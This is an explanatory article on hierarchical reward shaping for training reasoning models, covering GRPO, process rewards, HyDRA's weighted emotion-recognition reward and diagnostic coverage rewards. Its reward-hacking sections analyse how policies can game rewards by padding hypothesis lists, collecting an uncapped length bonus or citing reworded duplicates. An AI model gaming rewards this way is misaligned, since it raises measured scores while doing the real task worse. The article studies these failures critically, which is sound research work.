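# Hierarchical reward shaping: combining rewards for hypotheses, evidence and final answers when training reasoning models

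## Why reward anything besides the right answer?

Hierarchical reward shaping is a way of training language models to reason. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system receives a numerical score (the reward) for its behaviour and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Developers who use reinforcement learning to train models on mathematics, programming or diagnosis usually reward only a correct final answer. Hierarchical reward shaping adds rewards for what comes before the answer, such as proposing several hypotheses, tying claims to evidence or following a set procedure.

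Rewarding only the final answer is attractive because a computer can often check it, either by comparing a number with the known solution or by running code against tests. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, credits the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with popularising such checks as rewards and showing that they can substantially improve mathematical reasoning. Adding other rewards complicates a method that already works, so it needs a justification.

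### The vocabulary, in one diagnostic case

In an invented medical case, a model receives the record of a patient with sudden chest pain, low blood oxygen, a swollen left calf and a normal electrocardiogram, and must name the cause. It writes that a heart attack, pneumonia or a clot in the lung could explain the pain. It adds that the normal electrocardiogram makes a heart attack less likely, and that the swollen calf suggests a clot in the leg, part of which may have travelled to the lung. It answers "pulmonary embolism", which matches the reference diagnosis.

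The *reasoning trajectory* is everything the model wrote after receiving the record, including the answer. The *policy* is the model itself, treated as a rule that gives a probability to each possible output. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. In Yang and colleagues' formal treatment, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the current state with that token appended. Only the policy is random, so the model may write something different on a second run with the same record.

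An *outcome reward* is a score that depends only on the final answer or result. Here it is 1 for the correct diagnosis and 0 for any other. An *intermediate reward* is a score for anything else. For example, a rule might add 0.2 if the trajectory names at least two candidate diagnoses, or might check that the record actually mentions a swollen calf. A *process reward model* is a second model trained to score individual reasoning steps, and its scores are one kind of intermediate reward. It might give 0.9 to the step about the electrocardiogram and 0.3 to a step that dismissed pneumonia without a reason.

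Training a process reward model requires many labelled steps. For the PRM800K dataset, people judged each step of mathematical solutions. Because this is expensive, other groups label steps automatically by having a model continue from a given step many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. These step labels are therefore still based on the final answer.

### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

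Most current training of this kind uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or the older algorithm PPO. PPO needs a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead compares several attempts at the same prompt with one another.

For one prompt, the current policy writes a group of G trajectories, and the reward function gives each a score. The algorithm then computes an *advantage* for each trajectory i:

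A_i = (r_i − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here r_i is the trajectory's reward, μ is the group's mean reward, σ is its standard deviation, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A positive advantage pushes up the probability of every token in the trajectory and a negative one pushes it down, in proportion to the advantage's size. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability far from its value when it was sampled, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model.

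Suppose the policy writes four diagnoses for the patient and only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared deviations are 0.5625 for the right answer and 0.0625 for each wrong one. They average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is √0.1875, about 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about 1.73. Each wrong answer gets −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58, and the four advantages sum to zero.

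*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the formula has a simple closed form when rewards take only two values. If we ignore ε, a right answer has an advantage of √(wrong/right) and a wrong answer has −√(right/wrong), where "wrong" and "right" are the numbers of wrong and right answers in the group. In a group of 16, a single right answer gets 3.87, while eight right answers get 1 each. GRPO therefore reinforces right answers most strongly when they are rare. The size of the reward doesn't affect the advantages, since rewards of 10, 0, 0, 0 give the same advantages as 1, 0, 0, 0. So even a very small bonus can steer an update when nothing else differs within the group.

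Suppose all four diagnoses are wrong. Every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero, and so is every advantage. The same happens when all four are right. In either case, the developers have used compute on four trajectories that don't change the policy, except through the penalty for drift.

### Sparse rewards on hard tasks

Groups with equal rewards are most common on the cases where a model has most to learn. If a model solves a certain kind of case once in a hundred attempts, about 85 per cent of groups of 16 attempts (0.99^16) will contain no success, and the model will learn nothing from them.

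Even when a group contains a success, the outcome reward provides little detail because it gives each whole response a single score. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) defines this reward as r_t = 0 for every token t before the last, and R(x, y), the score of the complete response y to the prompt x, for the last token. With step-level rewards, the last token of each reasoning step receives a score and the others receive zero. Pan, Liang and Lin attribute the problem of *credit assignment*, working out what in a trajectory earned the result, to the sparsity of the outcome reward. Basic GRPO gives all tokens of a trajectory the same advantage. If the policy weighs the three hypotheses well, reads the electrocardiogram correctly and then makes a mistake in the last line, the update makes the good sentences less likely along with the mistake.

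Intermediate rewards address both difficulties. If four wrong diagnoses earn 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0 for how they handle hypotheses, their scores differ, so GRPO can use them to update the model. The update is useful only if the 0.2 rewards something that leads to right diagnoses.

### Lucky guesses

The other complaint is that an outcome reward gives a lucky guess as much credit as a sound derivation. A policy that writes "chest pain, therefore pulmonary embolism" for our patient receives the same reward of 1 as the careful trajectory.

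In *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (February 2026), Wang, Guo and colleagues tested how well existing rewards distinguish the two. They took mathematics problems from GSM8K and MATH and programming tasks from HumanEval, and had the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write several trajectories for each. They checked the final answers with a symbolic solver or by running the code. Separately, human raters used arithmetic checkers and code execution to help them score the validity of the intermediate steps from 0 to 1.

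Combining the two judgements gives four groups of trajectories. One example problem is to find the largest positive integer a such that a + b = 36 and a divides b. The answer is 18.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound process** | Near-ideal: derives a = 18 | Near-miss: derives a = 18, then writes 2 as the answer |
| **Unsound process** | Lucky guess: tries a = b, sees that 18 divides 18, and stops | Fully bad: picks 12, sees that 12 divides 24, and answers 12 |

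They then scored the trajectories with GRPO's outcome reward and with two process reward models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K and R-PRM-7B. The rewards correlated much more strongly with whether the final answer was correct than with whether the steps were valid. Lucky guesses scored about as high as near-ideal trajectories, and near-misses scored about as low as fully bad ones.

This result was almost inevitable for the outcome reward, which is little more than final correctness. The finding about process reward models matters more, because those models are meant to judge steps. Wang, Guo and colleagues suggest that they inherit a bias towards the outcome because developers typically train them on trajectories filtered by final correctness. That explanation fits poorly with a model named after PRM800K, a dataset whose step labels come from people. The experiment also scored finished text without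 training any model, so it shows that the rewards are biased but not how much the bias harms a policy.

Rewarding only the right answer should do more damage when the answer is easier to guess. Wang, Basu and colleagues split the probability of a right answer into p_r + (1 − p_r) × p_g, where p_r is the chance of reasoning to the answer and p_g is the chance of getting it some other way. On a multiple-choice question with four options, p_g is about a quarter. A policy that reasons its way to the answer 20 per cent of the time is then right 40 per cent of the time, so half of its successes are guesses, and GRPO reinforces these as strongly as the reasoned answers.

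The problem is smaller with open-ended questions. The same researchers classed 55.95 per cent of the MATH training problems as having answers from a bounded set, but most of these answers are hard to guess. The chance is about 1 in 21 for whole numbers between −10 and 10, and 1 in 200 for larger ones up to 100. Weighted by how often each type occurs, the researchers' figures imply that a random guess of the right type succeeds about 1.5 per cent of the time. Lucky guesses matter mainly on problems the policy can barely solve, where one may be the only success in its group and so receive the largest advantage GRPO can give.

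The proposed remedy, SignBalance, gives every right answer the same weight, however rare it is in its group. On a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, it averaged 43.1 per cent over four benchmarks with guessable answers, against 38.5 with GRPO, while both methods scored about 30 on four open-answer benchmarks. This pattern fits the guessing explanation, but DAPO, a GRPO variant that changes the clipping and sampling, came within 0.4 points of SignBalance over all eight benchmarks, so the gain is weak evidence about guessing in particular. Equal weights also still give a correct guess the same credit as a correct derivation, and a reward has to depend on the reasoning to separate them.

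Group Causal Counterfactual Policy Optimization, a method from Wang, Guo and colleagues, rewards reasoning steps as well as the final answer. It divides a trajectory into steps, adds small random disturbances to the model's internal representation at the end of each step, and measures how stable the distribution over answers remains. A second term lowers the reward for steps that are stable only because they carry no information. Combined with the outcome reward, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 68.6 to 71.8 per cent, compared with 69.6 for plain GRPO. Because the comparison tests the whole method at once, it does not show whether the gain came from fewer lucky guesses.

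### What "hierarchical" means

Researchers use "hierarchical" for different arrangements of rewards. Often they mean that they have sorted several rewards into categories. *Follow the Clues, Frame the Truth* (2026), which presents the emotion-recognition system HyDRA, uses the word for its combined rewards for structure, evidence grounding (whether the input supports the claims in the reasoning) and task performance. *Unveiling the Cognitive Compass* (2026), also on emotion, has a similarly structured reward, a weighted sum of four scores for the order of the reasoning steps, the correctness of the answer, the use of domain-specific language and the absence of contradictions.

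Dividing a reward into categories doesn't give any of them priority. Suppose a designer gives 1 point for the right diagnosis and up to 0.4 each for structure, hypotheses and evidence. A wrong diagnosis with full marks in the other three categories scores 1.2, while a right diagnosis with no marks in them scores only 1. A reward described as "hierarchical" in a paper's title can have the same problem, because the ranking depends on the weights.

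In a hierarchy of priority, the final answer would come first, and intermediate rewards would only decide between trajectories that tie on it. A correct diagnosis with no intermediate reward would then rank above every wrong one. A designer can get this order from a weighted sum by keeping the intermediate weights small enough that the intermediate rewards always total less than the reward for a correct answer. *Gating*, which means giving an intermediate reward only when some condition holds, usually that the final answer is correct, produces the same order.

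"Hierarchical" can also refer to levels of detail, such as a single step, a segment of several steps, or the whole answer. *Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model on single steps and on pairs of consecutive steps, so that an error corrected in the next step need not count as a plain failure. The hierarchy exists only in the training data; in use, the model scores one step at a time. *EmoLLM* (2026) builds levels into the reward itself, summing the scores for each turn of a dialogue and adding a weighted score for the whole dialogue. Each turn's score is itself a weighted sum over categories, so one system can be hierarchical in two of these senses at once.

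In the broad sense, hierarchical reward shaping means training with several kinds of intermediate reward alongside an outcome reward. These rewards are ranked only if the designer chooses to rank them.

### Reward hacking

Every added reward is one more thing that a policy can collect without doing the task better. *Reward hacking* is the usual name for raising the measured reward while doing worse at what the reward was meant to measure. Joar Skalse and colleagues gave the idea a formal definition in 2022. Write J_m(π) for the average measured reward of a policy π, and J_t(π) for its average true reward, the quantity that the designers actually care about. The measured reward is hackable if there are two policies, π₁ and π₂, that the two rewards rank in opposite orders:

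J_m(π₁) < J_m(π₂) while J_t(π₁) > J_t(π₂)

This can happen without the model intending it. Training won't necessarily arrive at the worse policy, but a step that increases measured reward can decrease true reward.

A reward that ranks single trajectories correctly can still rank policies incorrectly. In the diagnosis example, the true reward could be accuracy, while the measured reward gives 1 for a right diagnosis plus 0.1 for each hypothesis listed, up to five. A policy that is right in 70 per cent of cases and lists two hypotheses averages 0.9, while one that is right in 60 per cent of cases and pads every list to five averages 1.1. The measured reward therefore favours the less accurate policy, even though its weights respect priority in the sense above, since a wrong trajectory scores at most 0.5 and a right one at least 1.

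Wang, Jiang and colleagues found something close to this reversal when they used a process reward model to guide a 72-billion-parameter mathematics model. At each point the model wrote several candidate steps, and the procedure kept the one with the highest score. More candidates should lead to higher-scoring steps, but accuracy on test problems from PRM800K fell from 70.0 per cent with two candidates to 57.7 per cent with 24. With the reward model that had also learned from pairs of steps, accuracy rose from 72.2 to 80.0 per cent. The accuracies move in increments of about 1.1 points, which suggests a test set of only about ninety problems. The decline also does not always occur. In a second experiment, with automatically labelled training data, accuracy under the ordinary process reward model rose with the number of candidates.

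If the true reward includes sound reasoning, a policy can hack the outcome reward too. A policy that always names the most common cause of chest pain may be right more often than one that reasons through the patient's record but sometimes makes mistakes. An answer-only reward will then score the first policy higher.

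## How does a complete layered reward work?

HyDRA, the emotion-recognition system presented in *Follow the Clues, Frame the Truth*, combines six rewards. The March 2026 preprint gives the formulas, weights and results of switching rewards on and off. HyDRA's developers trained a small model to propose several explanations of what a person in a video feels, check them against the picture, sound and subtitles, and then decide.

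### The task and its score

Each clip lasts a few seconds, and the answer is a list of any number of emotion words, with no fixed vocabulary. *MER 2025* (Lian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a man who looks around wide-eyed, stutters, and asks why everyone is looking at him like that. The correct labels are "surprise", "nervous" and "dissatisfied".

Matching words exactly would penalise a model for writing "joyful" where the annotators wrote "happy". MER-FG, the benchmark on which HyDRA's developers ran their ablations (experiments that remove one part of a system at a time), therefore compares groups of words. The scoring procedure reduces each word to its base form, merges synonyms, and looks up the result on an emotion wheel, a chart with a few basic emotions at the centre and finer distinctions further out. Precision is the share of predicted groups that are correct, and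 recall is the share of correct groups that the model predicted. The score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The procedure averages F1 over five wheels twice, once using the coarse groups at the centre and once using the finer groups in the next ring. HyDRA scored 55.52 on the coarse groups and 30.48 on the fine ones, an average of 43.00. Unless otherwise noted, the HyDRA scores below are this kind of average over the benchmark's 1,200 test clips.

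### A supervised start, then GRPO

The base model is HumanOmni-0.5B, whose language component has about half a billion parameters. It scored 24.28 before further training. When the developers instructed it to propose, verify and decide without training it to do so, the score fell to 17.80, so they had to train the procedure into the model.

Training began with a supervised stage, in which the model learned to imitate worked examples. For fewer than 600 clips, a DeepSeek chat model turned written descriptions of each clip into a structured list of cues. A DeepSeek reasoning model then wrote a complete response in three blocks. The hypotheses block lists candidate explanations, each with the cues that support it. The reasoning block covers what the hypotheses have in common, where they differ, and which one to accept. The answer block contains the emotion words.

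The DeepSeek reasoning model had the correct labels in its prompt, along with an instruction not to quote them. The worked examples therefore compare hypotheses with the result already fixed. They can teach a small model how to lay out a comparison, but they are less effective at teaching it how to reach a conclusion from the evidence. This stage raised the score to 35.07.

The developers then trained the model with GRPO for 4,500 steps, using 12,000 other clips and sampling eight trajectories per prompt. They needed only the correct labels and reference cues to score the trajectories against, not example responses. GRPO raised the score to 43.00. Of HyDRA's 18.72-point gain over its base model, 10.79 points came from the initial supervised training and 7.93 from reinforcement learning.

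### Six rewards and their weights

The total reward is a weighted sum, R = Σ λ_k r_k, where r_k is the score on component k and λ_k is its weight. In the table, a condition in square brackets equals 1 if it holds and 0 otherwise.

| Reward | Weight | How it is computed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.0 | Wheel-based F1 of the answer, with a length penalty: number of true labels / number of predicted labels |
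| Format | 0.5 | Valid JSON (a standard data format) and blocks in the right order |
| Comparison blocks | 0.5 | [the common, differences and decision parts are all present] |
| Citation | 1.0 | α [common part names a hypothesis] + β [differences part names a hypothesis] + γ [decision part names the chosen hypothesis] |
| Evidence consistency | 2.0 | Share of the citations in the reasoning that match a cue listed in the hypotheses block; 0 if there are no citations |
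| Semantic grounding | 2.0 | Average of Q(s) over the model's evidence descriptions, where s is a description's closest similarity to any reference cue |

The developers say they scaled every component to between 0 and 1 before applying the weights, so α, β and γ in the citation reward should add up to 1.

A program checks evidence consistency by fuzzy text matching. It converts everything to lower case, removes punctuation, and checks whether the cited words appear anywhere in the cues that the model listed under its hypotheses. In ambiguous cases, it accepts a citation that is at least 85 per cent similar by edit distance, a measure based on how many characters one would have to change.

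Semantic grounding compares meanings instead. A small embedding model turns each evidence description into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. The reward function finds the reference cue closest to each description and converts their similarity s into a score Q(s), which is 1 when s is at least 0.7, 0.5 when s is between 0.5 and 0.7, and 0 below that. Three descriptions with similarities of 0.82, 0.61 and 0.30 would earn 1, 0.5 and 0. Their average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the weight of 2 gives 1.0 point.

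### A wrong answer that outscores a right one

The weights add up to 10. Accuracy has the largest single weight, at 4, but the other five total 6 and can together outweigh it.

In an invented clip, a woman smiles and tells a colleague that she is fine while her voice shakes. In the first trajectory, the model writes the three comparison parts in general terms, cites no cues, never refers to its hypotheses by name, and describes no evidence close to the reference cues. Its answer, "anxious, tense", has an accuracy of 0.9. In the second, the model describes the smile, the steady gaze and the shaking voice as the reference cues do, cites each of them, and names its hypotheses at every stage. It then decides that the smile best shows her feelings and answers "content, relaxed", which has an accuracy of 0.2.

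First trajectory: 4.0 × 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 4.6

Second trajectory: 4.0 × 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1.0 + 2.0 + 2.0 = 6.8

The published weights give the final answer no priority. In a group containing only these two answers, GRPO would give the wrong one an advantage of +1 and the nearly right one −1. The update would make the policy more likely to misread the woman's feelings while citing evidence well. The accuracy weight w would have to exceed about 7.1 to reverse the order, because the nearly right answer scores higher only when 0.9w + 1 > 0.2w + 6.

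It is unknown how often such reversals happened in training. When all eight trajectories earn a reward in full, it cancels out of the advantage, so the format reward may have had little effect once the supervised stage had taught the model the layout. If trajectories with well-grounded evidence also tend to have better answers, the two kinds of reward will rarely conflict.

### Switching the rewards off

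The ablations give some indirect evidence. The developers repeated the GRPO stage with different combinations of rewards, keeping the same training schedule.

| Rewards in use | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (supervised start only) | 35.07 |
| Citation only | 36.57 |
| Format only | 36.80 |
| Accuracy only | 37.50 |
| Semantic grounding only | 37.90 |
| All but accuracy | 38.40 |
| All but semantic grounding | 39.25 |
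| All but citation | 40.26 |
| All | 43.00 |

A policy trained without a reward for correct answers did slightly better than one trained only on that reward, plausibly because semantic grounding already carries much of the information in the answer. For example, a model that learns to notice a stutter has most of what it needs to answer "nervous". This would also explain why grounding was the most useful reward on its own.

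The developers call accuracy the dominant task-related signal. Removing it lowered the score most, by 4.60 points, but removing grounding also lowered it by 3.75. The combination matters more than any one reward. Accuracy alone added 2.43 points to the supervised starting model's score, and the other rewards without accuracy added 3.33. All of them together added 7.93, more than the sum of 5.76. GRPO with only the accuracy reward barely beat ordinary supervised training on the same amount of data, which reached 37.46, so in this experiment the advantage of reinforcement learning over supervised training came almost entirely from the added rewards.

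The table has only four switches for six rewards, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the comparison blocks or of evidence consistency, even though evidence consistency has a weight of 2.0. It also has no row for removing only the format reward. The developers mention that removing it gave high scores, but they kept it because they feared that responses would lose their structure over longer training. Because the table omits this result, readers can't tell whether the full set of rewards is better than the set without the format reward.

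In *AffectGPT-R1*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that adding more rewards made the same kind of model worse. They also used GRPO with a wheel-based accuracy reward, but on a different base model, AffectGPT, and a different test set. The model scored 62.52 before reinforcement learning and 66.49 after training with accuracy and format rewards. Adding a third reward, for agreement between the reasoning and the answer, lowered the score to 65.38. A fourth, for naming the right emotions in the reasoning, lowered it to 64.66, and a fifth, for reasoning that fits the video, lowered it to 59.53, below the starting point.

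Lian and colleagues attribute the decline to interference between rewards, but the size of the last drop suggests a problem with the fifth reward itself. For this reward, a multimodal model compared the trajectories in pairs and judged which described the person's emotions better. Training on it alone also harmed the model, which scored 59.93, and the researchers suspect the judge was unreliable. HyDRA's grounding reward compares text with a stored list of cues, which may be a steadier signal. The two results are compatible if the quality of the added rewards matters more than their number.

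AffectGPT-R1 scored highest, at 68.39, when the researchers removed the reasoning and rewarded only the accuracy of the emotion words. They suggest that their reasoning examples were noisy and that writing out the reasoning made the task harder to learn. HyDRA's developers compared different kinds of reasoning but never trained a version that answers directly. Their ablations therefore show that the added rewards improve a model that must reason, but not whether the model would do better without reasoning.

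### One, two or four hypotheses

HyDRA's developers also varied the number of hypotheses. The version with none reasons in a single line from the cues to the answer.

| Hypotheses | Coarse groups | Fine groups | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.14 | 26.88 | 39.51 |
| One | 49.24 | 25.50 | 37.37 |
| Two | 55.52 | 30.48 | 43.00 |
| Three | 54.48 | 26.05 | 40.26 |
| Four | 53.51 | 26.28 | 39.89 |

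They attribute the poor result for one hypothesis to confirmation bias, in which the model commits to a single explanation and then uses the verification stage to justify it. With two hypotheses, the model has to compare them. With three, the hypotheses begin to overlap, and with four the model may invent circumstances to fill the list, because a clip of a few seconds contains too little evidence to support that many.

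This explanation fits the averages, but the developers did not measure the mechanism it proposes. They could have tested for confirmation bias by counting how often the verification stage overturned the first hypothesis. Proposing several hypotheses also did not always help. The versions with three and four hypotheses did better than the version with none on the coarse groups but worse on the fine ones. Only the two-hypothesis version did better on both.

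If HyDRA's gains come from weighing alternatives, they should be largest when the face, voice and words conflict. The developers split the test clips by how strongly these cues conflict. On the coarse score, HyDRA led AffectGPT by 11.15 points on high-conflict clips and 6.69 points on low-conflict ones. The developers also state that HyDRA's score declines least under conflict. This is true for the fine groups, where its score rose by 0.43 points, but not for the coarse groups, where it fell by 0.73 points while the untrained base model's fell by 0.48. AffectGPT's score declined more than HyDRA's, but the two models also differ in architecture and training, so this is weak evidence about the effect of hypotheses in particular. Running the version of HyDRA without hypotheses on the same split would have been a fairer test.

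### Diversity and evidence

The developers describe their training as favouring diverse proposals, but none of the six formulas compares one hypothesis with another. For the woman with the shaking voice, a model could propose "she is nervous about her work" and "her job is making her anxious", name both, and earn the same full citation reward as if it had proposed anxiety and relief. Training could still reinforce varied lists indirectly, if they lead to more accurate answers. Because nothing in the reward discourages repetition, the overlap that the developers observed with three hypotheses is to be expected.

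Evidence consistency has a similar gap. Its program checks citations against a pool of cues that the model wrote a few lines earlier. If the hypotheses block contains the cue "she is crying" and the reasoning cites "she is crying", the citation counts as a match even when the woman in the clip is smiling. The reward measures whether the model keeps to its own list of evidence. This is useful because it discourages the model from adding new claims halfway through the argument, but the reward doesn't check whether the evidence is true of the clip. The text-matching test is also loose enough that, taken literally, it would accept a citation of the single word "she", because that word appears in the pool.

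Only semantic grounding brings in evidence from outside the trajectory, and it depends on the quality of the reference cues. These come from MER-Caption+, a dataset of about 31,000 clips. *AffectGPT* (2025) explains that models annotated the clips, with human knowledge guiding the descriptions and the filtering. Lian and colleagues, who organised the MER-FG benchmark, warn that the dataset's emotion labels may contain errors. HyDRA's developers filtered their 12,000 clips by hand for clarity and alignment. A language model then rewrote the descriptions as cues, so the grounding reward measures agreement with a largely machine-written account of the video.

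The function also measures only the precision of the evidence. It finds the best match for each description the model offers and averages the results, so the model isn't penalized for leaving out an important cue. A trajectory that mentions only the woman's smile, and not her voice, can get full marks for grounding.

### A penalty that can become a bonus

HyDRA's length penalty addresses a known way of exploiting the accuracy reward. In the AffectGPT-R1 experiments, the trained model produced long lists of emotion words. Synonyms fall into the same group, so they don't lower precision, and each additional word is another chance to match a correct group. Lian and colleagues tried three penalties that multiply the accuracy score. One equals the number of true labels divided by the number of predicted labels when the model predicts too many, and 1 otherwise. It stopped the overlong answers but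 lowered the score slightly, from 68.39 without a penalty to 67.79.

HyDRA's printed formula is the same ratio without the cap at 1:

P = L / L_pre

L is the number of true labels and L_pre is the number of predicted labels. With six true labels, P is 0.5 if the model predicts twelve labels. If it predicts only two, P is 3, which acts as a bonus instead of a penalty.

The effect can change which answer gets the highest reward. Suppose the true labels are "anxious", "nervous", "worried", "sad", "hurt" and "lonely", and an emotion wheel puts the first three under fear and the others under sadness. The table gives the accuracy reward for four answers, assuming that P multiplies F1 as in AffectGPT-R1. The developers say that all components lie between 0 and 1, which can't be true of the formula as printed, so the last two columns show two ways to make it true.

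| Answer | F1 | P as printed | P capped at 1 | Product cut off at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| anxious, sad | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| anxious, angry | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| anxious | 0.67 | 4.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

As printed, the formula gives the highest reward to a one-word answer that misses the woman's sadness, and it rewards a half-wrong pair more than the complete list. Capping the product at 1 would bring the reward into the stated range but give all four answers the same reward. Only the cap on P itself ranks the answers sensibly. The developers may well have used that cap in their code and left it out of the formula.

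The answer also affects the earlier comparison of 4.6 with 6.8, which assumed that accuracy contributes at most 4 points. If the formula was uncapped, "anxious, sad" would earn 12 points for accuracy, twice as much as all other rewards combined. The accuracy reward would then dominate, though partly because it favours short answers.

The developers report that the true lists usually contain five to eight words, while HyDRA's answers cluster at two. They take this as evidence that the penalty works and that the gains come from precise answers rather than from hacking. Such short answers do rule out the hack they had in mind, which is piling up labels, but the model could still be writing too few words in order to collect the bonus. An uncapped ratio would produce this sort of pattern, with two words where the annotators had six.

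There are also innocent explanations for the difference in length. The developers point out that two well-chosen words can cover the main groups in a longer list. The lists are long partly because, according to Lian and colleagues, annotators started with labels pooled from six competition entries and could add their own, a method meant to capture as many emotions as possible. The benchmark score also includes no length bonus, so HyDRA's 43.00 is not inflated by one. But two words are less likely to cover the finer groups, where HyDRA scored only 30.48. Separate precision and recall figures from before and after GRPO would show whether reinforcement learning made the answers more precise or only shorter.

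### How far the results reach

HyDRA's developers report one score for each configuration and no repeated runs. *AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a newer version of the AffectGPT-R1 study, gives some idea of the variation to expect. Three training runs with each of the three length penalties produced standard deviations between 0.10 and 0.33 points. If HyDRA's runs varied as little, most of the differences in its ablations would be real, though the 0.4-point difference between grounding alone and accuracy alone would remain doubtful. HyDRA's runs could easily vary more, because it trains a half-billion-parameter model with more rewards.

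The lack of repeated runs matters more because both ablations compare every variant with the same run of the full system. That run scored 30.48 on the fine groups, while no other ablation run exceeded 27.88. If that run was lucky, the cases for two hypotheses and for using all the rewards are both weaker. Both would still have some support, because a fine score of 27 would give the full system an average of about 41.3, ahead of every variant.

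The training schedule may also have favoured the full system. The developers chose 4,500 steps because evaluation scores peaked there, and the curve they present comes from MER-FG, the same benchmark they use to report the results. They then used this schedule for every ablation, although a policy trained on accuracy alone might have peaked earlier or later.

The comparison with other systems is also incomplete. HyDRA's developers report the best results on MER-FG, but the AffectGPT version in their table was trained on only 332 clips. In the benchmark's own results, Lian and colleagues report an average of 46.86 for an AffectGPT version trained on MER-Caption+, the source of HyDRA's reinforcement-learning clips. That version scores 3.86 points higher than HyDRA but has about fourteen times as many parameters.

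The developers lacked the computing power to do reinforcement learning on models of that size. They note that the best balance between diverse proposals and strict verification could be different for a larger model, and that two hypotheses may be too few for longer or more complicated scenes. All the experiments concern emotion, where a cue such as a trembling voice strongly suggests the answer. In mathematics, a policy can copy every given quantity correctly and still be far from a solution, so a grounding reward may contribute much less.

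## How can a reward ask for several hypotheses without paying for filler?

HyDRA's reward can give credit for two wordings of the same hypothesis. A model can also fill a list with distinct ideas that nobody familiar with the case would take seriously. To avoid rewarding either, a designer has to define what makes a hypothesis worth listing and score hypotheses by that definition.

### Variety between answers and within one answer

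Researchers use "diversity" to mean either variety between answers or variety within a single answer. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt. Of four answers about the patient with chest pain, two might give a clot in the lung as the diagnosis, one pneumonia and one a heart attack. A single answer can also list all three hypotheses and weigh them. Variety between answers mainly helps training, because a policy that tries more approaches is more likely to find one that works. A doctor who asks the model once sees only one answer, so she can compare hypotheses only if that answer includes several.

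Designers can measure variety by counting hypotheses, but a model can raise the count with any text. Semantic distance, which compares the embeddings of the hypotheses, is stricter because it excludes rewordings, though an absurd hypothesis may score well because it is far from the sensible ones. Mutual information measures how much of one hypothesis's content the others already contain. Coverage measures whether the list includes the correct hypothesis, and a model can achieve this by making the list long.

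Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DRA-GRPO*, apply a form of mutual information to variety between answers. They divide each answer's reward R_i by a measure of its redundancy:

R̃_i = R_i / (1 + Σ s_ij)

Here s_ij is the similarity between the embeddings of answers i and j, and the sum runs over the other answers in the group. Suppose four answers are correct, each with a reward of 1. Three are near copies, with similarities of 0.9 to each other, and the fourth has a similarity of 0.3 to each of them. Each copy gets 1 / 3.1, about 0.32, and the unusual answer gets 1 / 1.9, about 0.53. A wrong answer with a reward of 0 stays at 0 however original it is, so a correct answer always ranks above it. The method therefore can't help when every answer is wrong. When every answer is correct, GRPO's rescaling turns even a small difference in originality into a full-sized advantage.

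On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this adjustment raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 54.8 to 56.7 per cent with GRPO. With Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, accuracy rose from 56.0 to 58.2 per cent. Almost all of the GRPO gain comes from the two smallest benchmarks, where the adjusted model solved two more of the 30 problems in AIME24 and one more of the 40 in AMC23. Scores on two of the other three benchmarks did not change. The Dr. GRPO gain is spread over four benchmarks, so it is somewhat better evidence that the adjustment helps.

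### Scoring a list by the rank of the true disease

Variety within an answer is harder to reward, because most of the hypotheses in a good list are wrong. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Hua, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a reward for coverage that also depends on order and length. The model reads a patient's history and a description of tissue under the microscope. It lists up to ten candidate diseases, most likely first, and requests tests. After seeing the results, it gives a final diagnosis.

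During training, a larger model acts as judge and finds the position i of the true disease in the list of n candidates. The list then earns

R_d = e^(−i/τ) / Σ e^(−j/τ)

where j runs from 1 to n, and τ is a temperature that controls how quickly the reward declines with rank. A list without the true disease earns 0.

| Position of the true disease | τ = 0.8 | τ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First of three | 0.73 | 0.56 |
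| Second of three | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Third of three | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| The only disease listed | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The formula discourages filler by making the rewards for the three positions add up to 1, so an additional candidate's share comes out of the others' shares.

It also discourages sensible alternatives. The average reward for a list is a weighted average of the probabilities that each candidate is right, so it can't exceed the highest of those probabilities. A model with accurate probability estimates therefore maximises this reward by naming only the most likely disease. Suppose three diseases have probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. Naming only the first earns 0.50 on average, while naming all three earns 0.44 at the lower temperature and 0.40 at the higher one.

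The reason to list more candidates comes from the prompt, which asks for all plausible diagnoses, and from a second reward, which adds 0.1 if the judge finds that the requested tests could tell the candidates apart. The table gives no bonus to a list with one candidate, on the assumption that it leaves nothing to tell apart.

| Candidates listed | τ = 0.8 | τ = 0.8 with bonus | τ = 1.5 | τ = 1.5 with bonus |
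|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Two | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Three | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

With the bonus, two candidates are best at both temperatures. Three are clearly better than one at a temperature of 0.8, but slightly worse than one at 1.5 before rounding.

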